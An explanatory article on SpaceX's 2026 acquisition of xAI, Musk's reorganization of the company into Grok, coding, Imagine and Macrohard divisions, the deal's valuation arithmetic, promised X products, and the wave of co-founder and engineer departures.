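# The February 2026 reorganization of xAI into four divisions

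## What was xAI, and why did SpaceX buy it?

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the chatbot Grok. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it. Eight days later Musk told xAI's staff that they would work in four divisions: one for Grok and its voice products, one for coding, one for the image and video generator Imagine, and one, Macrohard, for software that Musk wants to do the work of whole companies. The company has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceXSI in October.

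### The founders

xAI began with a Nevada filing in March 2023 by Elon Musk and Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Musk launched the company publicly on 12 July, with a stated mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". He had helped create OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, but left its board in 2018 and had often criticized it since. That March, he also signed a letter with other technology leaders calling for a pause in the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that it was odd to sign such a letter while speeding up one's own effort.

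xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh a declared public purpose alongside profit. It had given up that status by May 2024. Its first outside adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential dangers from AI.

Eleven researchers and engineers started the company with Musk, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI* listed their names from xAI's website. Most had worked at Google or DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London. The career details below come from Metz and McBride and from the staff profiles Fortune (2023) compiled in November.

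| Co-founder | Before xAI |
|---|---|
| Jimmy Ba | Assistant professor, University of Toronto |
| Igor Babuschkin | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Zihang Dai | Google |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, as a technical program manager |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind, as a research engineer |
| Christian Szegedy | Google, for nearly 13 years |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google, as a research scientist |
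| Greg Yang | Microsoft |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto, with a DeepMind internship |

Six of xAI's eleven founders had left by 11 February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), which counted Musk as a twelfth founder.

### What the company made

Grok is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Training sets the billions of numbers that its behavior depends on. Engineers run vast amounts of text through the program, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error between each prediction and the fragment that actually followed. Ba is best known for a 2014 paper with Diederik Kingma on one such algorithm, Adam. In later rounds of training, the developer adds examples that people have written, labeled or graded. The whole process can occupy thousands of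 specialized chips for weeks or months.

Running a trained model is called inference. The model's numbers stay fixed, and the chips compute a new answer to each question. Training is a large cost that recurs with each new model, while the cost of inference rises with the number of users and the length of the work they ask for. A company that wants to lead in AI has to pay for both, and both need data centers.

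An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. A user gives it a goal, and the model writes an instruction, such as a command to open a file or test a piece of code. Ordinary software runs the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the model determines that it has finished.

*xAI Blasts Off*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the products xAI had by the time of the sale. Besides Grok, they included Aurora for generating images from text, Grok Imagine for video, Grok Code for programming, and Grok Voice, a spoken assistant. SpaceX was already a customer, and xAI had built it a space-focused version of Grok called Spok.

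### Money, X and management

xAI raised money quickly. After a first $135 million in 2023 it took in $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, then $5 billion in shares and $5 billion in debt in mid-2025. The last round before the sale, the Series E, came to $20 billion. Tesla, Musk's car company, put in $2 billion of that, to the surprise of its own shareholders, as Fortune (2026) reported. The share sales add up to roughly $37 billion, although investors had not yet paid for about an eighth of the Series E shares at the end of January 2026.

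At its launch, xAI described itself as separate from X Corp., the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Less than two years later, on 28 March 2025, xAI bought X with its own shares. The deal valued X at $33 billion after debts and xAI at $80 billion, so X's shareholders received 33/113, or about 29%, of the merged company. xAI gained X's data and a ready audience for Grok. Musk ran both the buyer and the seller, as he would again when SpaceX bought xAI ten months later.

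Formal control of xAI was concentrated in Musk's hands. He was president, treasurer and chief executive from the X merger until the sale, and sat on the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract to buy xAI, refers to a "sole director" of xAI, so Musk was the only board member. xAI also rented property from a company Musk owned, and it bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025.

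Under this arrangement, large staff changes could come suddenly. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team, then its largest team. Annotators, whom xAI calls AI tutors, sort and explain the raw data used to train Grok. Business Insider reported the layoffs after seeing messages to staff, and Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) relayed its report. The dismissed workers were generalist tutors. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* said that they would be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November and that xAI was hiring specialist tutors.

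### The terms of the purchase

SpaceX and xAI signed the merger agreement on Saturday 31 January 2026 and set the closing for the following Monday. SpaceX paid in shares, exchanging each xAI share for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or about one SpaceX share for every seven xAI shares. People who worked for xAI could instead take $75.46 in cash for each eligible share, so the usual description of the deal as "all-stock" is not quite accurate. xAI survived as a limited liability company wholly owned by SpaceX.

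The valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI first became public through unnamed sources. KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, a Reuters story, attributed both figures to one such source and a price of about $527 per share in the combined company to another. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported the same two valuations from its own sources, some of whom said that a staff memo gave the combined total.

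The merger agreement supports these numbers. Dividing the cash price of $75.46 per xAI share by the exchange ratio of 0.1433 gives $526.59 for a SpaceX share, which matches the reported $527. xAI had about 3.19 billion shares outstanding on 30 January. Adding the Series E shares still to be paid for, staff options and other stock awards brings the count to 3.34 billion. At $75.46 each, those shares come to $252 billion, which is consistent with $250 billion as the price SpaceX agreed to pay.

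The division of ownership follows from the two valuations:

- Former xAI shareholders: 250 / 1,250 = 20%.
- Existing SpaceX shareholders: 1,000 / 1,250 = 80%.

An investor with 1% of SpaceX, worth $10 billion on paper, now held 0.8% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, a stake also worth $10 billion. The investor lost nothing if xAI was actually worth $250 billion. If xAI was worth only $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1.15 trillion and the investor's stake $9.2 billion, and xAI's shareholders would have gained the difference.

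The 20% is a round figure. The agreement canceled any xAI shares that SpaceX owned, and some staff may have chosen cash. Counting actual shares gives a slightly lower figure of 18%. SpaceX had 12.5 billion shares on 1 May 2026, after a five-for-one split, and xAI's outstanding stock would have converted into about 2.3 billion of them. Most of the difference probably comes from 200 million restricted SpaceX shares (a billion after the split), which the agreement counts as outstanding but a valuation might leave out.

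Harici's *SpaceX acquires xAI for $250 billion*, citing the Financial Times, reported that SpaceX based the price on xAI's last funding round, in which outside investors valued the company at $230 billion. SpaceX's own last valuation, from a sale of existing shares, was $800 billion. At those valuations xAI's shareholders would have received 22% of the combined company, so the final terms were slightly more favorable to SpaceX's shareholders. The funding round is limited evidence that the price was fair, because it priced only a small stake in xAI and no rival bid for the whole company. SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously. Musk alone gave the xAI board's approval, though the deal also needed a majority of xAI's shareholder votes. In its later accounts SpaceX treated the purchase as a transaction between companies "under common control" and restated its past results as if it had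 already owned xAI.

### Why SpaceX bought it

In the statement announcing the deal, which SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reprinted, Musk justified the deal by arguing that the Earth cannot supply enough electricity for the large data centers AI will need. He proposed that SpaceX launch data centers into orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. Forrester (2026), in *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*, quoted his estimate that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years". *xAI Blasts Off* called the idea highly speculative, in part because it is hard to get rid of heat in a vacuum.

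Outside analysts looked first at xAI's finances. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX. Accounts that SpaceX published later support the comparison. In 2025 its rocket business brought in $4.1 billion and its satellite internet business, Starlink, $11.4 billion. The remaining $3.2 billion came from the AI segment, which includes X and was losing money. Bloomberg also wrote that much of xAI's revenue came from Musk's other businesses. Of those businesses, Tesla paid only $2 million to xAI in 2025 and $4 million for advertising on X.

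*xAI Blasts Off* took a similar view of the motive, concluding that the most direct effect of the purchase was to give xAI better access to capital, first through SpaceX's revenue and soon through its value as a listed company. SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public later that year. xAI's competitors included Google and Microsoft, which can pay for data centers out of existing profits.

The two explanations are compatible, since data centers in orbit would also take a great deal of capital. But the financial one fits the timing much better, because Musk estimated that the savings from orbit were two or three years away, while xAI already had bills to pay. Its subsidiaries have leased computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, under three contracts that commit them to about $20.2 billion in payments. They paid $885 million of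 that in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees the leases, so the parent company itself may not be liable for the debt.

SpaceX's shareholders took on new risks in return. *xAI Blasts Off* pointed out that an established aerospace business with a reported profit margin of around 50% was now exposed to a possible AI bubble. The Reuters reporters expected regulators and investors to ask about Musk's overlapping roles, and about engineers, technology and contracts moving between the companies. They also noted that NASA, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which have billions of dollars in contracts with SpaceX, have some authority to review such a merger for national security risks.

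## What did Musk announce at the February 2026 meeting?

Musk presented the four divisions at an xAI all-hands meeting on the evening of Tuesday 10 February 2026. The New York Times heard the meeting, according to ABS News Service's *Elon Musk Floats Plan for Moon-Based A.I. Satellite Factory* (2026). Other outlets, including Newser in *Musk Says He Plans to Build Factories on the Moon* (2026), were repeating the Times's account by late the next morning. xAI posted a 45-minute recording on X that Wednesday. BusinessGhana called this a rare step and said the Times report may have prompted it.

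On Wednesday afternoon Musk also wrote on X that xAI "was reorganized a few days ago to improve speed of execution", according to AIChief. He had apparently decided on the new structure before he presented it.

News reports disagree on the date of the meeting. Tuesday is more likely, because the Times had reported on the meeting before xAI released the video on Wednesday. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to Wednesday, and Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* says Musk announced the reorganization that day, probably because both reports draw on the video.

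The fullest written record is *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), an AI-assisted transcript of a video that a commentator had shortened by cutting the silences. It garbles names; Manuel Kroiss, for example, seems to appear as "Mro", "Macro" and "Micro". But it is probably more reliable than the press on who warned recruits that work at xAI is "a grind". Reuters attributed the warning to Musk, while the transcript attributes it to a presenter from the Grok team. The same speaker goes on to describe joining xAI as the opportunity of a lifetime, which would be an odd thing for its founder to say.

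### The four divisions

Musk called the divisions the company's "main application areas". Reuters named the person in charge of each.

| Division | Task | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | The main language model, the chatbot and the voice products | Aman Madaan |
| Coding | A model specialized in writing and debugging software | Manuel Kroiss |
| Imagine | Generating and editing images and video | Guodong Zhang |
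| Macrohard | AI agents that use a computer as a person does and, eventually, do the work of whole companies | Toby Pohlen |

The three co-founders among them, Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen, had all left by 28 March, according to The Next Web (2026).

A presenter told staff that the separate teams working on the main Grok model and on voice would merge. Coding got its own division, and its presenter described it as one of the company's highest priorities.

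The leads' responsibilities overlapped more than the table suggests. Kroiss also took charge of machine learning infrastructure, the software that all four divisions use to train and run their models. Zhang, who led Imagine, said he also worked on coding. The transcript gives this speaker's name as "Gone", but he is almost certainly Zhang, since he says he works with "Macro" on coding and the talk then turns to Imagine with the words "we also do imaging". Two of the four leads therefore worked on coding, and one of them also controlled software that the other divisions depended on, which gave coding an advantage in any competition for engineers or computing time.

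In a 2025 organization chart, *The People Running Elon Musk's xAI*, Wayt described frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings as Musk pushed staff to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. At that time the X and xAI teams still worked largely apart. The February plan also left X outside the four divisions, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, presented the social network's plans separately.

### The teams they shared

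Beneath the divisions Musk placed what he called "infrastructure layers". Their members introduced themselves in turn, nearly always ending with an appeal for recruits. According to the transcript, they covered four kinds of work:

- **Product infrastructure.** This team runs the Grok website, user logins and the API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to Grok. Many of its members work in London.
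- **Expert data and testing.** Specialists in fields such as medicine, finance and law judge Grok's answers and produce examples for training. Voice actors and video editors do the same for speech and video.
- **Machine learning infrastructure.** These engineers write the software for training and inference. Smaller groups handle reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task), internal tools, and kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chips. Another group adapts JAX, a programming library for numerical computing, to xAI's very large clusters.
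- **Computing and networking.** This team keeps the chips, cables and operating systems working at the data center in Memphis. Other staff there design and build the halls.

A presenter from machine learning infrastructure explained why the training software is difficult to write. For Grok 3, an earlier model, xAI wanted 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to complete each training step together before starting the next. Each step took about five seconds, and one broken chip or network switch could hold up all the other chips.

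Failures are routine at that size. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes, or roughly every 315 steps. The software has to detect the fault, work around it and keep running. xAI's engineers found at around 30,000 chips that their program could not do this reliably, and they rewrote almost half of it.

Only about 15 people worked on this early stage of Grok 3's training, roughly seven of them on the training system. The presenter cited the team's small size as a reason to join xAI. But with so few people, a few resignations could remove much of the company's knowledge of a system that every division relied on.

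The testing team was part of a wider change. Musk said xAI was moving away from common public benchmarks, which he considered poor measures of usefulness, and would instead ask experts whether Grok's answers in their fields were correct and useful. This fits the layoffs of September 2025, when xAI dismissed generalist tutors while hiring specialists. Expert judgment is probably a better guide to whether a lawyer or an engineer can use an answer, but the experts work for xAI, and outsiders cannot repeat their tests as they can with a public benchmark.

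### Size and speed

Musk said xAI was reorganizing because it had grown. "We're organizing the company to be more effective at this scale," he said. He argued that a few dozen people can just talk to one another, but several hundred need more structure. He compared the company to an organism that starts as a single cell and develops organs and limbs.

Thirty people form 435 possible pairs, and 300 people form 44,850, far too many for everyone to keep up with everyone else. Splitting the 300 into four equal teams leaves 11,100 pairs within teams, about a quarter as many.

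Growth explains the timing less well. Two co-founders had resigned that same week, and Musk attributed their departures to growth too, saying that some people are better suited to a company's early stages. In *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*, Oreskovic (2026) mentioned reports of internal tension over the pace of product development. By late March, Musk was describing xAI as being "rebuilt from the foundations up" (quoted in The Next Web), which sounds more like repairing a company in trouble than the next stage of healthy growth.

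Musk claimed that xAI was first in several areas, including voice and image generation, but told staff that a technology company's position at any one moment was not what counted. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." He said xAI was moving faster than any other company and that no one else was close.

An example shows what this would take. Suppose that xAI is six months behind a rival, so that the rival was at xAI's present level six months ago. Suppose also that the rival makes one month of progress each month and xAI makes 1.25. The gap then shrinks by a quarter of a month every month, and xAI draws level after 6 / 0.25 = 24 months. More generally:

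time to catch up = gap / (xAI's speed − rival's speed)

The time xAI would need to catch up depends heavily on the difference in speed. At 1.5 months of progress per month, xAI would catch up in 12 months, and at 1.1 it would need 60. If xAI kept to 1.25 but the rival sped up to 1.15, it would also need 60 months. If the rival reached 1.25 too, xAI would never catch up.

Acceleration, the other half of Musk's formula, works more slowly at first. If xAI started at the rival's speed and each month sped up by 2% of that speed, it would gain about 0.01 × *t*² months on the rival after *t* months. It would close a six-month gap in a little over 24 months, by which point it would be working almost 1.5 times as fast as the rival.

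Musk's principle is therefore mathematically correct if the faster company stays faster for long enough. In practice, a company's current position affects its later speed. A leader has more customers and can spend the money they pay on chips and researchers. In January 2026, ChatGPT had 64.5% of visits to AI chatbot websites, Google's Gemini had 21.5% and Grok's site had 3.4%, according to Reuters, citing the analytics company Similarweb. Better models can also speed up work on their successors. xAI's coding presenter said this was already happening with Grok's coding model, but rivals with stronger coding models could benefit in the same way.

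Musk cited xAI's age as evidence of its speed. He said the company was two and a half years old, while its competitors were five, ten or even twenty. This comparison measures average speed since founding, which favors latecomers because they can read published research, hire people who have already built such systems and buy newer chips. For example, a lab that came within six months of a ten-year-old rival in 2.5 years would have covered 9.5 years of the rival's progress at nearly four times the rival's average pace, yet it could now be moving more slowly.

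xAI's rapid start in video generation has the same weakness as evidence. Going from nothing to a competitive product in six months is impressive, but it does not establish how fast a company can move once there is no one left to copy. As for the main model, The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* linked the departures partly to frustration that Grok had failed to catch up.

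### The promises for X

Musk also announced products for X, some with rough dates. He promised a separate chat app "in the next few months", and X released XChat for the iPhone and iPad on 24 April, a little over ten weeks after the meeting, as MacRumors reported in *XChat App Now Available* (2026). 9to5Mac's *XChat, X's standalone messaging app, launching soon with these features* had given the App Store date as 17 April, a week before the actual release.

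The app had most of the features Musk had described, including audio and video calls, disappearing messages and a way to block screenshots. He had also promised desktop sharing, but MacRumors did not list it among the launch features. X said that XChat encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them. At the meeting, Musk had promised to publish the code within a few months, which would let outsiders look for weaknesses.

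A separate app fit oddly with Musk's larger plan for X. He told staff that people should be able to live their lives on the X app, using it for messages, payments and Grok. Engadget remarked in *XChat, the standalone app for messaging on X, is available on iOS* that a standalone messenger seemed like the opposite of an "everything app".

X Money, a payment service, took much longer. Musk said that employees were already testing it and that he expected a limited test with outside users "in the next month or two", or by about 10 April, followed by a release to all X users worldwide. In March he promised early public access in April, according to Business Today's *X Money next* (2026). But *X launches stand-alone XChat app on iOS* noted that the payment service was still not publicly available when XChat came out in late April.

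X Money launched in the US on 27 July, about three months late and only for paying subscribers, as Washenko (2026) reported in *X Money begins limited US rollout*. Accounts differ on whether users still needed an invitation. Hall (2026), in *X Money officially launches in the US with Apple Wallet support*, described the service as moving beyond an invite-only beta, or test version. A day later, AP reported in *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026) that customers still needed one. Hall's account implies that X had let some outsiders in earlier, so Musk may have met his target for the limited test, but he missed his target for public access.

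X Money, which is not itself a bank, uses the services of Cross River Bank. It offered customers 6% interest if they deposited at least $1,000 and paid for an X subscription. The subscription costs at least $8 a month, or $96 a year, so anyone who subscribed only for the interest would have to deposit more than $1,600 to come out ahead.

The worldwide release was further off. In November, nine months after the meeting, X Money was testing transfers to bank accounts in 27 countries and territories, according to EconoTimes' *X Money Beta Offers Bank Wires to 27 Countries and Territories*. The fee was $1.65 plus 0.65% of the amount, or $8.15 on a transfer of $1,000. Letting existing customers send money abroad is a much smaller step than opening X Money to X's users in those countries.

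Bier said that X had just passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue from subscriptions after a holiday promotion. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's subscription income by twelve. By that method, X needed about $83 million in one month, so it may not have collected $1 billion in any year.

Figures in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its share-sale filing, make the claim plausible for X and Grok combined. X's subscription revenue grew by $157 million in 2024, and revenue from X and Grok subscriptions together grew by another $365 million in 2025. The 2025 total was therefore at least $522 million, an average of more than $130 million a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, their subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier. They reached an annual rate of $1 billion, or $250 million a quarter, if they earned at least $73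 million in the first quarter of 2025.

The claim is harder to support for X alone. The original filing listed about 4.4 million paying X subscribers and 1.9 million for Grok, according to Social Media Today. To produce $1 billion a year, X's subscribers would have to pay an average of about $19 a month, more than twice the price of the cheapest plan. Including Grok's subscribers lowers the average to about $13. Bier's figure probably covered both products, unless a large share of X's subscribers had chosen its more expensive plans.

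Bier and Musk also spoke of more than a billion users. Social Media Today quoted Musk as explaining that this was the number of people who had the X app installed, and that about 600 million used it in an average month. SpaceX's filing gave a lower figure of 550 million monthly users for March 2026, up from 520 million in December. Musk told staff that he expected well over a billion people to use X every day, roughly twice the monthly figure for March.

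## Who left xAI, and were they pushed?

By the night of the all-hands meeting, six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left or said they were leaving. Four left one at a time between mid-2024 and January 2026. The last two, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced their departures within about a day of each other.

| Co-founder | Exit | Stated reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
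| Christian Szegedy | February or May 2025 | Not reported |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | "time for my next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" |

Kosic's move became public through Mathews's *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left* (2024), and most of the later departure dates come from Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Szegedy's departure date is uncertain. Nolan put it in February 2025, but Wayt, writing only a few months after the event, gave May in *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*. Yang left for medical reasons that were partly related to the job. According to DoNews' *xAI*, he said that intense work had brought out his symptoms, and he planned to stay on as an informal adviser.

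Headlines reported that half of the founders had left, which is correct only if Musk is counted as one of them. Developments Today's *Another Monday Night Exit* listed the six who remained: Musk, Manuel Kroiss, Zihang Dai, Toby Pohlen, Guodong Zhang and Ross Nordeen. Excluding Musk, xAI had lost six of eleven founders, or 55%. This is the better measure of how well xAI retained its founders, since Musk was very unlikely to resign from a company he controlled.

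### The other leavers

Reporters' counts of the departures ranged from at least six to at least ten. Nolan counted at least six researchers besides Wu and Ba, and NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI* counted at least seven employees since the start of the year. TechCrunch's *Senior engineers, including co-founders, exit xAI amid controversy* counted nine engineers, including the two co-founders. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* gave the highest figure, at least ten engineers in a week, but added that some had left weeks earlier.

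These counts rely on posts on X, which are imperfect evidence. xAI did not respond when NBC News asked whether the people behind the accounts had worked there and resigned. AIChief reported that as the news spread, people who had never worked at xAI posted joke announcements that they were leaving it. The counts could also be too low, because someone who has just lost a job has less reason to announce it than someone starting a company.

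xAI did not say how many people it had dismissed. Musk wrote on X that the reorganization "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", but he gave no number and did not say whether the exits were voluntary, as Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*, pointed out. The only broad figure covers a longer period. The Information later reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the SpaceX purchase, through layoffs, firings and resignations. That total excludes the co-founders. It confirms that xAI did dismiss people in 2026, but not how many lost their jobs in the week of the meeting.

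The Deep Dive put xAI's remaining staff at more than 1,000, so even ten departures would be about 1% of the workforce, but the seniority of those who left mattered more than their number. Wu led the work on reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Ba oversaw research and safety. In *xAI*, an organization chart from November 2025, Wayt (2025) had named Wu and Zhang as two of the company's most important figures, and Musk had promoted both that year. Nolan reported that xAI had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering over the previous year.

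### What Musk and the leavers said

Musk presented the exits as a side effect of growth. At the meeting he thanked the people who had left and wished them well, but he did not name any of them there or in his post. The phrase "parting ways" could describe a firing, a negotiated exit or a resignation that he welcomed. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, so Musk had a reason to make the departures sound like his own decision. Investors would worry more about a company that could not keep its researchers than about one that had chosen to replace them.

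The posts from those who left were friendly and gave few reasons. Wu wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", which suggests he wanted to work in a smaller organization. Ba thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team. His phrase about recalibrating his gradient is a joke from his own field, where the gradient determines which way to adjust a model's numbers during training. According to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), he also predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within twelve months. Given that prediction, it is a little surprising that he left a company with so much computing power when he did.

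Shayan Salehian, who had spent more than seven years at Twitter, X and xAI, announced on 7 February that he had left to start something new. He praised Musk for teaching him "maniacal urgency". Another engineer, Ayush Jaiswal, had written a day earlier that he would spend a few months with his family, according to AIChief.

Vahid Kazemi, who had worked briefly at xAI on models that handle images and sound as well as text, was blunter, writing on X that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. He told NBC News that he had worked around 12 hours a day, including weekends and holidays.

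Kazemi also thought the merger had put people off, because a small AI lab can grow much faster than a trillion-dollar space company. This matters to staff who hold shares. The purchase valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. If xAI's business grew tenfold to $2.5 trillion while the rest of SpaceX stayed at $1 trillion, shares in an independent xAI would be worth ten times as much. Shares in the combined company would be worth only 2.8 times as much, because its total value would rise from $1.25 trillion to $3.5 trillion.

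The merger may also have made it easier for employees to leave. Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, suggested that those with shares now had more money to pursue their own ideas, and the merger agreement did let staff take cash for eligible shares. This would help explain why so many of those who left were starting companies.

Two former employees who spoke to Field anonymously described a company that copied its rivals. One said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase," releasing new versions quickly but never producing a clear advance on OpenAI or Anthropic. The other said it made almost no risky bets. The first also described disagreements among leaders over which features to build, and infighting that sometimes stalled the work. Both complained that xAI neglected safety. They had left before the reorganization, so their accounts are better evidence of why people were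 unhappy at xAI than of what happened in the week of the meeting.

Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*, similarly attributed the previous twelve months' turnover to very heavy workloads, a requirement to work in the office and lucrative offers from rivals. He added that controversies over Grok had hurt morale.

### Dismissed or resigned?

The only public evidence on whether Wu and Ba were pushed out is the order of events and the reports of unnamed colleagues. A termination letter, a severance agreement, or a resignation letter dated before the reorganization would be the strongest evidence, and sworn testimony would also help, but none of these has become public.

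Several people left too early for the reorganization to have been the cause. Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin and Yang left between three weeks and about twenty months before the meeting. Kazemi told NBC News that he had resigned a week before the merger announcement, which would have been in late January. Of the co-founders, then, only Wu and Ba could have lost their jobs in the reorganization.

It is unclear whether the reorganization came before or after Wu's and Ba's exits. Musk said it happened "a few days ago", which would put it at about the time of Wu's announcement or slightly before, but Bloomberg described it as following both exits. Neither Wu nor Ba appeared among the leaders of the four divisions. Musk may have prompted them to go by leaving them out, or he may have drawn up the list knowing that they were leaving.

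Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* relayed a Financial Times report that Ba resigned because of tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance. If so, Ba left by his own decision but under pressure. Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, wrote that Musk commonly either fires people at his companies or makes them so miserable that they quit, and that this seemed to have happened again that week. In such a case, both men could be telling the truth if Ba said he had resigned and Musk said the company had parted ways with him.

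Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and SpaceX in California on 9 June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim's claims remain allegations, but a court can examine the supervisor, date and motive he names, whereas Musk's post about "some people" contains almost nothing to check.

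Kim's account also conflicts with what Field heard about who was responsible for safety. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, and Ba ignored his instructions to do so. One of Field's sources blamed Musk, saying Musk saw safety measures as a form of censorship. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, whose director was xAI's first outside adviser.

On this evidence, Musk's statement is probably true of some employees but a poor explanation for the departures as a whole. Several people who announced their exits had left or resigned too early for it to apply. Ba seems to have resigned after a dispute, and it is unclear whether Wu chose to go.

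### The hiring drive

"We are hiring aggressively," Musk wrote in the same post. The meeting was partly a recruitment event, since engineers at other companies could watch the recording. *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, the transcript of the edited recording, shows what the company thought would attract them.

The main attraction was computing power. A presenter from the coding team told potential recruits that xAI had the equivalent of a million H100 chips to train the best coding model in the world. This strongly appeals to AI researchers, who usually need many chips to find out whether an idea works at scale. At a lab with too few, they have to wait their turn or test the idea on a smaller model, where it may behave differently.

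Presenters also promised small teams and little bureaucracy. One told recruits that they would have no "organizational overhead" and wouldn't need to write documents before starting work. He credited small teams and plentiful computing power for how quickly xAI had built its voice product, which went from nothing to a competitor for OpenAI's in six months.

This pitch was hard to reconcile with Musk's argument that a larger xAI needed more structure. One of Field's sources said that many decisions about what to release were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. An engineer could get an answer quickly that way, but the pitch left out that the answer might depend heavily on what Musk wanted. The other source said that people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

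The coding team appealed for people who were good at training models, or low-level software engineers interested in systems design. Another presenter suggested that engineers who wrote kernels or compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, should ask whether that work was still worth doing by hand, and come to xAI to automate it instead. A member of the Macrohard team asked his colleagues to search their phone books and LinkedIn contacts for the smartest people they had worked with, and said he wanted recruits who were clever, driven and nice.

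The presenters were open about the workload, and the warning about "a grind" matches Kazemi's account of 12-hour days. This candor may save time by deterring people who would soon leave anyway, but it also reduces the number of applicants, particularly among experienced researchers with families and other offers.

In March 2026, a month after the meeting, Musk apologized to applicants whom xAI had turned down, and the company began to approach some of them again. This was a sensible way to find candidates quickly, since they had already shown an interest in xAI, but it was also an admission that the company had turned away good people. By then xAI had a greater need to hire, because two more co-founders had just left, and Fortune (2026) counted about a dozen senior engineers who had left before them.

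### Where the leavers went

xAI was hiring in an expensive market. Meta reportedly offered top AI researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web, or as much as $75 million a year. Only a few stars could expect anything close to that, so the figure says little about the offers an ordinary xAI engineer might receive. Meta did hire some of the people who left xAI after the purchase, The Information reported, as did Thinking Machines, another AI company.

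Of the six co-founders who had left by the meeting, Kosic is the one who most clearly went to a direct competitor. PCMag's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders* described him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. In *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, eWeek could not establish whether a rival had recruited Wu or Ba, or what they would do next.

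Several engineers chose to start companies, some of them together. Former xAI staff founded Nuraline, an AI infrastructure company. One of its founders wrote that learning should continue after a model has been trained and improve "every part of an AI system". Another former employee said he was building something to speed up scientific research.

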